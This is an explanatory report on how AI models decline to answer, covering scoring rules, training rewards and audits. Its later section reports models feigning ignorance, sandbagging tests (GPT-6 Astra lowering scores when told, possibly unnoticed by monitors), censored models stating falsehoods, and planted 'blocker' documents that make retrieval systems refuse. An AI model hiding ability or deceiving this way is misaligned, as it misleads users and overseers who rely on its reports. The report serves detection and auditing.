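| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who competes on accuracy has a reason to leave it out. But with a penalty of 1, the check raised every score. Even without the check, stating the rule helped, most of all for Grok 4 and GPT-5, which had declined few of the plain questions.

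The check also raised accuracy by one or two points when the rule set no penalty. In that condition, the researchers changed the check so that the model picked the better of its two answers instead of declining. This is weaker evidence for open rubrics because a developer could do the same on an ordinary test.

At *L* = 3 and *L* = 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by declining every question. A negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were correct at *L* = 3, and fewer than 90% at *L* = 9, even though the question included the penalty for a wrong answer. The models declined more often as the penalty rose, but not nearly often enough to avoid negative scores.

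Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a threshold. A model could do well on open rubrics and still answer a question about a drug dose with no more caution than one about a film. Testing for this would require questions that don't state the penalty and graders who agree on how bad each error is.

### A score that rewards declining

A test can also err in the other direction. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe a test of 6,000 difficult questions on subjects such as law, health and software. The models have no documents or search tools, and the prompt tells them that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong. The test reports three figures. Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly. The net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, which is the penalty scale with *L* = 1. The hallucination rate is

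wrong answers / (wrong + partly correct + declined).

This measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. It differs from the share of answers that are wrong because the denominator leaves out correct answers. Three made-up models show how it works.

| Correct | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Selective accuracy | Net score | Score at *L* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
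| 68 | 22 | 10 | 69% | 76% | 46 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 94 | 1% | 83% | 4 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% | – | 0 | 0 |

The model with 68 correct answers has a very poor hallucination rate, and the model with five has an excellent one, although the second would be nearly useless as an assistant. The net score ranks them more sensibly at *L* = 1, with the first model ahead. They tie at *L* = 3, and the second model leads at higher values because the penalty for the first model's 22 errors then outweighs the points for its extra correct answers.

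The top row is plausible. In the standings of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a revision launched in October, Claude Fable 5.1 has an accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46, which implies that about 22% of its replies were wrong. These standings predate Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

| Measure | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net score | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54 | Claude Opus 5.5, 48 | Claude Fable 5.1, 46 |
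| Accuracy | Claude Fable 5.1, 68% | Claude Fable 5.1 at another setting, 67% | Claude Opus 5.5, 66% |
| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | Gemini 4 Argon, 4% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 11% | Command A+, 14% |

Gemini 4 Carbon answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly, as calculated from its net score and hallucination rate. It gave fewer correct answers than Fable 5.1, either because it could answer fewer questions or because it declined more that it could have answered, but it made less than a quarter as many errors. At *L* = 3, it would score about 45 and Fable 5.1 about 2.

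MiniCPM5-1B, a model with only one billion parameters, had the lowest hallucination rate in the listing for the previous version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*. Its rate was 1%, which means it declined or partly answered 99% of the questions it didn't get right. GPT-6 Astra had the highest net score, and Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy.

The hallucination rate shows what a model does when it lacks the answer, which matters to a developer who wants the model to pass such questions to a search tool. But it doesn't show how far to trust the answers a model gives. In the original results, GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 81% and Claude 4.5 Haiku had a rate of 26%. Their accuracies were 39% and 16%, which implies that, leaving aside partly correct answers, about 44% of GPT-5's answers and 42% of Haiku's were correct.

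The net score can also reward declining too much. When the test appeared in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that declined every question would have ranked fourth. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version could lower the penalty to 0.5. That would lower such a model's rank, but it would also make guessing worthwhile whenever the chance of being right is above one in three. Reporting scores at several penalties would be more informative.

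### Training for correct answers

Before anyone scores its replies, a model learns in pretraining to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Kalai and colleagues show why this leads to errors even if every sentence in the text is true.

Suppose that 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once. An estimate that goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing puts the chance that the next question concerns an unseen fact at roughly the share of facts seen only once. The model has learned that a date follows the words "was born on", but the training text doesn't show which date is right for an unseen birthday, so the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Capital cities appear many times, so models rarely get them wrong.

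The result applies to models that reproduce the statistics of their training text. Later training can teach a model to decline instead of guessing if it rewards declining, but much of it doesn't. For example, developers improve models' mathematics and coding with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a problem many times and training makes the successful attempts more likely. A program checks the final answer, and "I don't know" fails the check.

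*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) measured the side effects with more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright. In one, a user states a dog's prescription in milligrams per kilogram and asks how much to give, but leaves out the dog's weight. The researchers created others by deleting the information needed to solve ordinary mathematics problems.

When they should have abstained, two models trained to reason at length did so 24% less often on average than the models they were built from. They did worse even on mathematics and science. They often invented the missing information, and sometimes they expressed doubt in their reasoning but left it out of the final answer. Giving one of them more room to reason raised its accuracy on answerable problems but did not help it abstain, and sometimes made it worse at abstaining.

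A separate comparison followed one model family, Tülu 3, through its training stages. Training on example replies and on preferences between replies mostly improved abstention, and the stage that rewarded checkable answers then reduced it. This supports the view that the reward is the cause. But the models date from 2024 and 2025, and increasing reasoning effort gave mixed results for OpenAI's o1, so newer reasoning models may behave differently.

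A system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the user's question, made both ordinary and reasoning models abstain more often without making them decline many more answerable questions. The prompt described the kinds of question that call for abstention, so part of the gain may come from telling the models what to look for. Developers can add a similar prompt to a real service, though Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that a prompt fixes the underlying weakness in reasoning about uncertainty.

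### Teaching by example

The most direct way to teach abstention is to include it in the training examples. Joren and colleagues fine-tuned models on retrieved passages and replaced some of the correct answers with "I don't know". In one version, they did this only where the context was insufficient. These models often answered more questions correctly, but they still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained.

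An example of "I don't know" teaches a model to decline appropriately only if the model lacks the answer. In *Divide-Then-Align*, Sun, Xie and colleagues (2025) therefore sorted questions by whether the model could answer from memory and whether the retrieved passages contained the answer. They then built pairs of replies and trained the model to favor the preferred reply over the rejected one.

| Answer in memory? | Answer in passages? | Preferred reply | Rejected replies |
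|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Correct answer | "I don't know" |
| Yes | No | Correct answer | Wrong answers prompted by the passages, and "I don't know" |
| No | Yes | Correct answer | Wrong answers, and "I don't know" |
| No | No | "I don't know" | Wrong answers, and the correct answer |

They started from models that earlier researchers had trained to cope with irrelevant passages. One of these, based on Llama 2 with seven billion parameters, never declined. After the new training, it declined 65% of the questions whose answer was in neither its memory nor the passages. The share of its answers that counted as correct rose from 46% to 65.5%.

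The published rates imply that, per 1,000 questions, the training removed about 43 correct answers and 317 wrong ones. This raises the total score if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.14 times the credit for a correct one. The scoring gives no credit for a correct answer that was in neither place, so the number of wrong answers avoided may be slightly lower. When only the passages contained the answer, the model's success rate fell from 62% to 53%.

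In the last row of the table, the training rejects even the correct answer. Sun and colleagues reason that rewarding correct answers without evidence would encourage speculation. If the model rarely gets a question right from memory and the passages don't help, a correct answer is mostly luck, and rewarding it would teach the model to guess on similar questions. But the same training would also discourage sound inferences from partial evidence.

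### Reinforcement learning with a penalty for errors

Reinforcement learning can reward abstention directly if it scores correct, wrong and declined answers differently. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, so *L* is 1. The paper compares this with a two-way reward, which gives −1 for both abstentions and wrong answers. These are the averages for Llama 3.1 8B over four question sets, with retrieved documents.

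| Training | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Score per 100 questions at *L* = 1 | Score at *L* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% | −16 | −125 |
| Examples of correct answers | 41.1% | 58.9% | 0% | −18 | −136 |
| Examples, with "I don't know" for unknown answers | 40.1% | 48.8% | 11.1% | −9 | −106 |
| Two-way reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% | 5 | −91 |
| Three-way reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% | 26 | −12 |

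The two-way reward produced the most correct answers and almost eliminated abstention, as the arithmetic of guessing predicts. The three-way reward produced about 8 fewer correct answers and 29 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions than the two-way reward, so it is the better choice when the penalty for a wrong answer is above about 0.27. It still scores below zero at *L* = 3, so a service that applies that penalty should not use this model without a further filter.

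Wei and colleagues also tried giving half a point for declining, or deducting half a point. A correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so answering scored better on average than declining only when the chance of being right was above 75% in the first case, or above 25% in the second. These results are for CRAG, the question set they used for training.

| Reward for declining | Implied threshold | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Score at *L* = 1 | Score at *L* = 3 |
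|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 31 | −23 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37 | −2 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 35 | 3 |

They conclude that the best reward for declining is 0 and that a positive reward makes the model too cautious. That is true on their own measure, which has *L* = 1. At *L* = 3, the model that earned half a point for declining does best, as Chow's rule predicts.

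A reward can change whether a model declines only if it differs between guessing and declining on the same question. *FAITH* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds a bonus or deduction to the reward for correctness, depending on whether the model knows the subject and answers consistently. As the formula is written, this adjustment is the same for every reply to a given question, so it does not by itself give declining a higher reward than guessing.

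Rewarding abstention during training can also lead an agent to decline almost every question. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained search agents with 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed reward for declining. A reward of 0.05 should make declining worthwhile only when the chance of being correct is below 5%. But an agent trained from scratch declined 99.9% of questions with that reward, whereas it answered 49% correctly when trained without any reward for declining.

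Zhang and colleagues explain that declining is much easier to learn than searching in several steps. An agent that hasn't yet learned to search well finds few answers, so declining can be its best choice. Once it always declines, it gets no more practice at searching. Agents first trained on 5,000 worked examples did not end up always declining.

Their remedy is to base the reward for declining on how often an earlier version of the agent answered the question correctly. In their preferred setting, declining earns about 0.13 points before further adjustments if the earlier version succeeded half the time, and about 0.45 if it almost never succeeded. With the worked examples, the agent trained with this reward got 52.9% of questions right and about 28% wrong. A fixed reward of 0.2 led to about as many wrong answers, but only 48.8% of answers were right.

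Whether the adjusted reward is best overall depends on *L*, the penalty for a wrong answer. A fixed reward of 0.6 gave 43.8% correct and 14.1% wrong answers, which scores about 30 points per 100 questions at *L* = 1, compared with 25 for the preferred setting of the adjusted reward. A more cautious version of the adjusted reward also reached 30.

*Abstain-R1* (2026) also distinguishes between abstentions. It gives a basic reward for declining in the right format, and more if the model then gives a clarification that matches a reference. Such a clarification is closer to what users of the World Bank assistant asked for than a bare "I don't know".

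### One model for several thresholds

All of these methods build a single level of acceptable risk into the model, so a hospital and a quiz app would need different versions. A more flexible model would adjust to a confidence threshold given in the prompt. Earlier researchers tried to train one by varying the penalty from question to question, but the model behaved the same at every threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to a detail of the training method.

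The method, GRPO, has the model write several replies to each question. It subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. Training makes replies with positive results more likely. Suppose two of eight replies decline and six are wrong.

| Penalty *L* | Rewards (declined, wrong) | After subtracting and dividing | After subtracting only |
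|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, −1 | 1.73, −0.58 | 0.75, −0.25 |
| 9 | 0, −9 | 1.73, −0.58 | 6.75, −2.25 |

Dividing by the spread cancels out the size of the penalty, so the model gets the same training signal at *L* = 1 and *L* = 9 unless a group contains correct, wrong and declined replies together. He and colleagues found that such groups were rare.

They therefore leave out the division. The penalty then grows without limit as the threshold approaches 100%, so a few questions with high thresholds can dominate the training. To prevent this, they gradually scale down all the rewards at high thresholds as training goes on. Scaling every reward for a question by the same factor doesn't change which reply is best.

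As the threshold stated in the prompt rose from 10% to 90%, the resulting four-billion-parameter model went from declining 19% of questions to 49%, averaged over eight tests. Its selective accuracy rose from 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% it was supposed to reach.

Results were much worse on obscure facts. On a version of SimpleQA, a larger model with 30 billion parameters got only 8.3% right when it answered everything. Across thresholds from 0 to 90%, its selective accuracy fell short of the target by an average of 37 points, about the same shortfall as if it had got 8.3% of its answers right at every threshold. So on these questions, the training taught the model to decline more often but hardly taught it which answers to keep. He and colleagues note that a model that lacks the facts has little basis for telling good answers from bad. Such a model should decline nearly every question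 at high thresholds, but this one didn't.

Training a retrieval system in this way is even harder, because retrieved documents can distort a model's confidence. *CalibraRL* (2026) trains models to answer from documents or abstain, and measures confidence by averaging the probabilities the model gives to the word pieces in its reply. This measure requires no extra runs of the model, but developers should check it on questions where the search has failed.

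### Rewarding support

Developers can reward correct answers only on questions whose answers they already know. Rewarding answers that sources support is easier, because a program can check for support without knowing the correct answer. The risk is that the model learns to produce answers that are easy to support, whether or not they are correct.

| Answer | Chance of being correct | Chance that a search finds a supporting page |
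|---|---|---|
| Little-known answer | 70% | 30% |
| Popular answer | 30% | 90% |

When the correct answer is little known and sources support a popular but wrong one, rewarding a model for support rather than correctness trains it to give the popular answer. This is the Red Bull problem again, except that training now makes the model more likely to repeat the error.

If a system earns a point for each supported answer and loses none for searching, the reward also encourages it to keep searching until it finds a page that supports its answer.

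A model can raise its score on a long report by adding claims that are easy to cite. If sources support seven of ten claims, the support rate is 70%. Adding ten supported claims, such as the year a company was founded, raises it to 85% without correcting any of the three unsupported ones. A reward for each supported claim would encourage the same padding.

Rewarding support as well as correctness can still encourage guessing. If the penalty *L* for a wrong answer is 3 and every supported answer earns a bonus of 0.5, whether or not it is correct, the confidence threshold for giving a supported answer falls from 75% to 62.5%. The system then has an incentive to take more risks whenever it has a source. A safer design gives the full point only to answers that are both correct and supported, gives less for a correct answer without support, and deducts the same penalty for every wrong answer.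 This keeps the threshold for supported answers at 75%.

There is little evidence that models learn these habits. Zhang and colleagues rewarded their search agents for the quality of their citations, as judged by another model. They warn that misinformation in the searched collection or the judge's biases could shape what the agent treats as true, but they did not measure this effect. The experiment by Liu and colleagues on faithful reasoning can't settle the question, because it rewarded answers for being correct as well as for being supported.

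GopherCite's results on TruthfulQA come closer, because its developers trained it partly on raters' preferences for plausible and supported answers. But the results include no comparison with a copy trained only to be correct, so they can't show that the reward was the cause.

Researchers could measure the effect of the reward directly by training two copies of one search agent on a collection with known false pages, rewarding one copy when sources support its answers and the other when its answers are correct. They could then compare how often each copy gives a wrong answer that its source agrees with, how many pages it opens before it stops, and how many of its claims are relevant to the question.

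## Whether declining can hide ability or be misused

When a model declines a test question, the result doesn't show what it could have answered. Suppose three systems all reply "I don't know" when asked what year a certain dam opened. The first cannot answer because nothing in its training or documents mentions the dam, and any year it named would have a 2% chance of being right. The second is unsure, and would name 1936 with a 60% chance of being right. The third can answer with a 97% chance of being right, but withholds the year because its operator has told it not to discuss the dam.

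If the threshold is 75%, Chow's rule explains why a model would decline to give an answer that is 2% or 60% likely to be correct, but not one that is 97% likely. A model may withhold an answer without any deliberate intent, because its training made it too cautious or because its prompt forbids it to answer from memory.

Asking a model why it declined doesn't reliably reveal the reason. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three lightweight commercial models true-or-false logic questions with "Unknown" as an extra option. Every question had an answer, but the models chose "Unknown" about a third of the time. They then had to choose between two explanations, that they lacked the ability or that the question was unanswerable, and they chose the second in at least 94.6% of cases.

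### What a test score leaves open

Suppose a system gets 50 of 100 questions right and 5 wrong, and declines 45. If it kept those 55 answers and had to answer the other 45 too, its accuracy could be anywhere from 50%, if it got all 45 wrong, to 95%, if it got them all right. The width of this range always equals the share of questions the system declined.

Systems usually decline harder questions, so it isn't safe to narrow the range by assuming that the system would get 91% of the declined questions right, as it did with the others. GPT-5 mini's results on SimpleQA, for example, put its accuracy between 16% and 79%, and when it had to guess, it reached only 22%.

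The purpose of the test determines which end of the range matters. A customer who wants a useful assistant should look at the lower end, and a developer checking for a dangerous ability should look at the upper end. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the upper end for questions about biological and chemical threats. Astra declined many of these because they seemed harmful. These are safety refusals rather than abstentions, but the arithmetic is the same. On one set of 60 multiple-choice questions, Astra scored 63.3%, or 90% with every refusal counted as a success. OpenAI's warning level was 80%, so whether Astra reached it depends on the 16 refused questions. Astra would have needed to get 10 of them right, and random guessing among four options would have given it about 4. On two other tests, both ends of the range fell on the same side of the warning level, so the refusals did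 not affect the result.

In *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers*, Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas (2023) treat abstentions as missing data and ask when a tester can estimate the score a system would get if it couldn't abstain. If the system always declines certain questions, the tester can't learn how it would do on them, however much data there is on the others. The tester can estimate the score if every question has some chance of getting an answer and the test questions are new to the system.

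One way to arrange this is to make the system answer a random tenth of the questions it would otherwise decline. Suppose it would decline 450 of 1,000 questions and gets 500 of the rest right. It answers 45 of the 450 and gets 9 right. At that rate, it would get about 90 of the 450 right, and its accuracy would be about 59% if it had to answer everything. With only 45 answers, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 65%, but that range is much narrower than the 50% to 95% possible without them. Choe and colleagues suggest that regulators may need to require some of these answers from systems in safety-critical uses. A hospital could collect them in a test and keep them away from patients.

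### Checks for withheld answers

A tester who wants to know why a system declines can change the conditions and see what happens. The three causes predict different results.

| Check | The system cannot answer | The system is unsure | The system withholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require a best guess | It does about as well as chance | It beats chance but stays below the threshold | It is usually right, unless it also gives false answers |
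| Lower the stated penalty | It answers more, mostly wrongly | It answers more, starting with its most confident answers | It may keep declining |
| Ask again without documents | It still declines | It may become more or less willing to answer | It answers if the documents, or a rule about them, were the cause |
| Compare with matched questions | It declines both sets about equally | It declines both sets about equally | It declines one set much more often |

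**Requiring a best guess.** When Ling and colleagues removed the "Unknown" option, the models correctly answered about 66% of the questions they had declined, against 50% for random guessing. They conclude that the abstentions came from a bias rather than inability. The models had some ability, but we would also expect a score of 66% from an unsure model, which should decline at an error penalty of 3. The models' written reasoning is better evidence of withholding. In about 41% of the abstentions, a separate program judged that the reasoning had reached the right answer before the model chose "Unknown".

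Forcing a system to guess can expose deliberate wrong answers only if the system gives them more often than chance would. Neuropsychologists use this method to detect patients who fake memory loss. On 45 questions with four options each, someone who knows nothing will get about 11 right, and will get 3 or fewer right less than once in 500 tests. A score of 3 therefore suggests that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tested this method on small language models instructed to do badly. The models tended to favor certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers. A model that always picks the second option will get about a quarter of the questions right if the right answers are spread evenly across positions, so its score looks like honest guessing.

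**Lowering the stated penalty.** An unsure system should answer more questions as the penalty for wrong answers falls, starting with those it is most confident about. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, found that models roughly work this way. They first made four models, including GPT-4o, answer 1,000 factual questions with four options each, and measured the models' confidence in their answers. They then added the option to abstain. Confidence in the original answer predicted abstention about ten times as strongly as other explanations, such as the question's topic. One model abstained less when they strengthened a confidence signal inside it and more when they weakened the signal. The models also adjusted how often they abstained when the prompt stated a confidence threshold.

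Kumaran and colleagues fit a logistic regression, as Joren and colleagues did, but used it to predict abstention from the model's confidence and the question's difficulty. A tester could use the resulting curve to look for exceptions. Suppose a model usually abstains on 4% of questions when its confidence is 90%, but abstains on 60% of questions about one company at the same confidence. Something other than uncertainty is probably causing the difference. The tester couldn't identify the cause from the curve, and could miss the problem entirely if the model's confidence had also been lowered.

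Being able to answer a declined question doesn't prove that the system was wrong to decline it. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) trained versions of a model with different penalties for errors, then gave the mathematics problems each one declined to a version trained with no penalty. That version solved a third of the problems declined at a penalty of 1 and 75.2% of those declined at a penalty of 10. At a penalty of 10, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 91%, so declining was still the better choice on average. But declining greatly affects a test of ability. The version trained with a penalty of 10 declined about a third of all the problems, so its accuracy alone would leave out problems that the no-penalty version could solve, about 25% of the total.

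If a system declines with documents in its prompt but answers correctly without them, the cause is probably the documents or an instruction about how to use them. A tester can find out which by removing one at a time. Irrelevant documents made the Qwen model that Zhou and colleagues tested decline in this way. The check doesn't show whether anyone intended the effect, and it is useless for private facts, which no model could know without the documents.

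The tester can also compare the declined questions with questions of similar difficulty on a different subject, or keep the questions the same and change the user. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) took the second approach. It gave three models identical questions with short biographies of users who differed in education, command of English and country of origin, then counted refusals and questions that a model answered correctly for some users but not for others. Because the questions are the same, their difficulty can't explain differences between users. Difficulty could still explain differences between subjects, since two questions that people find equally hard may not be equally hard for a model.

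### False ignorance

*Refusal Steering* (2025) lists feigned ignorance as one way a model can refuse. In its example, a model asked to explain evolution replies that it is "drawing a blank". That reply would not be believable from a modern model, but it would be hard to question if the topic were an obscure chemical or a minor official.

The best-documented case of a model withholding knowledge comes from political censorship. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied Chinese models that had learned in training to avoid subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. Two Qwen3 models often refused, changed the subject or stated falsehoods, but occasionally gave correct details in reply to the same question. A model can easily guess the answer to a true-or-false question, but it would not guess that people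 commemorate the protests with candles and the image of Tank Man, so even one detailed correct answer is good evidence that the model has the knowledge. The models could also classify their own false replies as false almost as well as an uncensored model could.

These models mostly refused or misled rather than claiming ignorance. The researchers also chose questions that drew poor answers, so the results don't show how common the behavior is. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) provides a clearer example of false ignorance. The researchers trained a model to write replies that fit a female user while denying that it knew the user's gender. A model can therefore use a fact and deny knowing it, but in both studies developers had trained the model to hide what it knew.

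OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra can lower its score on a test when told to, and doubts that its monitors would reliably notice if the model did this secretly.

Training can also make a model claim ignorance as a side effect. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) compared small models trained to describe themselves as incapable with copies trained to describe themselves as capable. The "incapable" versions favored "I don't know" by about 7 to 16 points more than the "capable" ones. The researchers also compared the two on questions that both answered correctly when "I don't know" was not an option, which helps separate a change in how a model talks from a loss of knowledge.

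### Uncertainty as an excuse

An operator can use abstention to turn people away without openly rejecting them. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical lender that wants to avoid certain applicants. A regulator might notice if the lender rejected them, so it marks them as "uncertain" and sends them to a slow review with extra demands, and many give up.

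To show that this is possible, they trained a loan-repayment prediction model to report low confidence for one group: people under 35 with a credit score below 600 who wanted a loan for home improvements. The model's predictions for this group were still right 94% of the time, and its overall accuracy stayed at about 92%, so an auditor who checked only accuracy would have found nothing wrong.

The false doubt does show up as poor calibration, because the model is right far more often than its confidence suggests. Their audit therefore works as follows:

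1. The auditor supplies past cases with known outcomes.
2. The lender commits to one model and runs it on those cases.
3. The lender sorts the predictions into bands by confidence, and compares the average confidence in each band with the share of predictions that were right.
4. The model fails if the gap in any band exceeds a published limit.

The lender doesn't have to reveal its model because it uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets one party prove it did a calculation correctly without disclosing the private data it used. The proof also stops the lender from inventing better confidence scores for the audit.

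Suppose that 400 of the auditor's cases fall in the band around 60% confidence. The model is right for 60% of the 300 ordinary applicants, which matches its confidence, but for 94% of the 100 applicants in the targeted group. Its overall accuracy is 68.5%, which is 8.5 points above its confidence, so it fails if the limit is 5. But if the auditor's data contained only 10 people from the targeted group, the gap would shrink to about 1 point and the model would pass. The audit works only if the data include enough of the people whom the lender wants to avoid, and a lender that has long avoided them will have few records of whether they repay.

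Rabanser and colleagues point out that a model can also be poorly calibrated by accident, so a failed audit is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove bad intent. Computing time is another obstacle. The proof took 0.42 seconds per case for the loan model and an estimated 333 seconds per image for a model that estimates age from faces, or almost four days for 1,000 images. A large language model would take far longer. The audit also covers only the confidence scores. A lender whose scores pass could still apply a stricter threshold to some applicants, so an auditor should inspect the thresholds and final decisions as well.

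Outsiders can misuse abstention too. *Machine Against the RAG* (2024) showed that one planted document can make a retrieval system decline a particular question. Unlike misleading documents, which lead to wrong answers, these "blocker" documents leave the user with no answer. A company might use one to keep people from learning about a product recall. The documents that worked best in that study were easy to detect. Still, making a system abstain whenever its sources disagree gives outsiders more power to block its answers. Repeating the question without the suspect document would show whether that document caused the system to decline.

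### Who gets fewer answers

Abstention can also treat groups unequally without anyone intending it. In a made-up case, a system answers 900 questions from a majority and 100 from a minority.

| | Majority | Minority | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy if it answers everything | 810 of 900 (90%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 87% |
| Accuracy if it answers only when confident | 490 of 500 (98%) | 20 of 40 (50%) | 94% |
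| Coverage if it answers only when confident | 56% | 40% | 54% |

Declining raises overall accuracy from 87% to 94%, but a developer who looked only at that figure would miss the effect on the minority. This group now gets fewer answers, and those answers are less accurate than before, because the system is often confident and wrong about them.

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found this pattern in real data. Average accuracy rose on all five sets of images and texts they tested as the models declined more. On a set of sentence pairs, declining half the cases raised accuracy from 77% to 95% for the second-worst group, but only from 65% to 75% for the worst. On photographs of celebrities, accuracy for the worst group fell.

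This happened because the models relied on misleading clues. For example, a model trained to detect fluid around the lung in chest X-rays may instead learn to detect the tube that doctors insert to drain it. It then does poorly on patients who have fluid but no tube, who most need a diagnosis because they haven't been treated yet. Abstention helped every group when Jones and colleagues first trained the models to be about equally accurate across groups, but that training required knowing which group each example belonged to.

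Later work has mostly confirmed the problem and shown that it is hard to fix with a threshold. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) explains that models tend to be least certain about under-represented groups, so these groups lose the most answers. A developer could cap the error rate for each group separately, but a group with more errors would then get fewer answers, as *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) acknowledges. In the made-up case, if the system can only sort answers into confident and unconfident, a 10% cap would let it answer all of the majority's questions and none of the minority's.

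*The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) proves that groups have equal coverage at every threshold only if confidence scores have the same distribution in every group. The size of the coverage gap depends partly on which confidence score the developer uses. On a set of bird photographs, one common score gave a larger gap than another for all three models, but on a second set of images neither score consistently gave the smaller gap. Even if groups had equal coverage, their accuracy could still differ.

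Abstention rates can differ between groups without being unfair. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) examined a system that predicts how school pupils will do on mathematics questions, and found abstention rates of 19–22% for every gender recorded. The rates rose with age, from 15–18% in the younger year groups to 22–29% in the older ones, probably because older pupils get harder questions. Comparing the age groups on matched questions would test that explanation.

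Most of this evidence comes from systems that sort images or short texts into a few classes. Retrieval probably adds another source of inequality, because a system that declines when it finds no supporting source will decline most often on subjects that few people have written about. A farmer who asks about a regional crop disease may get "I don't know" much more often than one who asks about wheat rust, even if the model treats both farmers alike. Developers have to measure coverage and selective accuracy for each group of users to notice the problem.

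### Innocent explanations

Most abstentions probably don't involve hidden ability or bad faith. Models decline because they lack the fact, the search failed, training rewarded caution, or the prompt gave them the option. For example, when CustomGPT.ai's product declined questions that its documents could answer, its search had usually returned no citations.

If misuse is rare, even a good check will mostly raise false alarms. Suppose one system in a hundred withholds answers on purpose, and a check flags 90% of those systems and 10% of the others. Of 1,000 systems, it would flag 9 that withhold answers on purpose and 99 that don't, so only about 8% of its flags would be correct.

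A second piece of evidence can change this a great deal if it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. The case that a system is withholding answers is strong when it gives correct, detailed answers under one condition but claims ignorance under another, and when it does this mainly for one subject or one group of people, at confidence levels where it normally answers. If the system instead abstains according to its confidence across all subjects, and abstains less as the penalty for wrong answers falls, uncertainty is the better explanation.

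Neither pattern shows intent, since a badly chosen training set could also make a model avoid one subject. To establish intent, an investigator needs the operator's records of the prompts, the training examples, the thresholds and the dates on which they changed. If abstentions about a product rose on the day someone edited the prompt, the investigator can restore the old prompt and check whether the model starts answering again.
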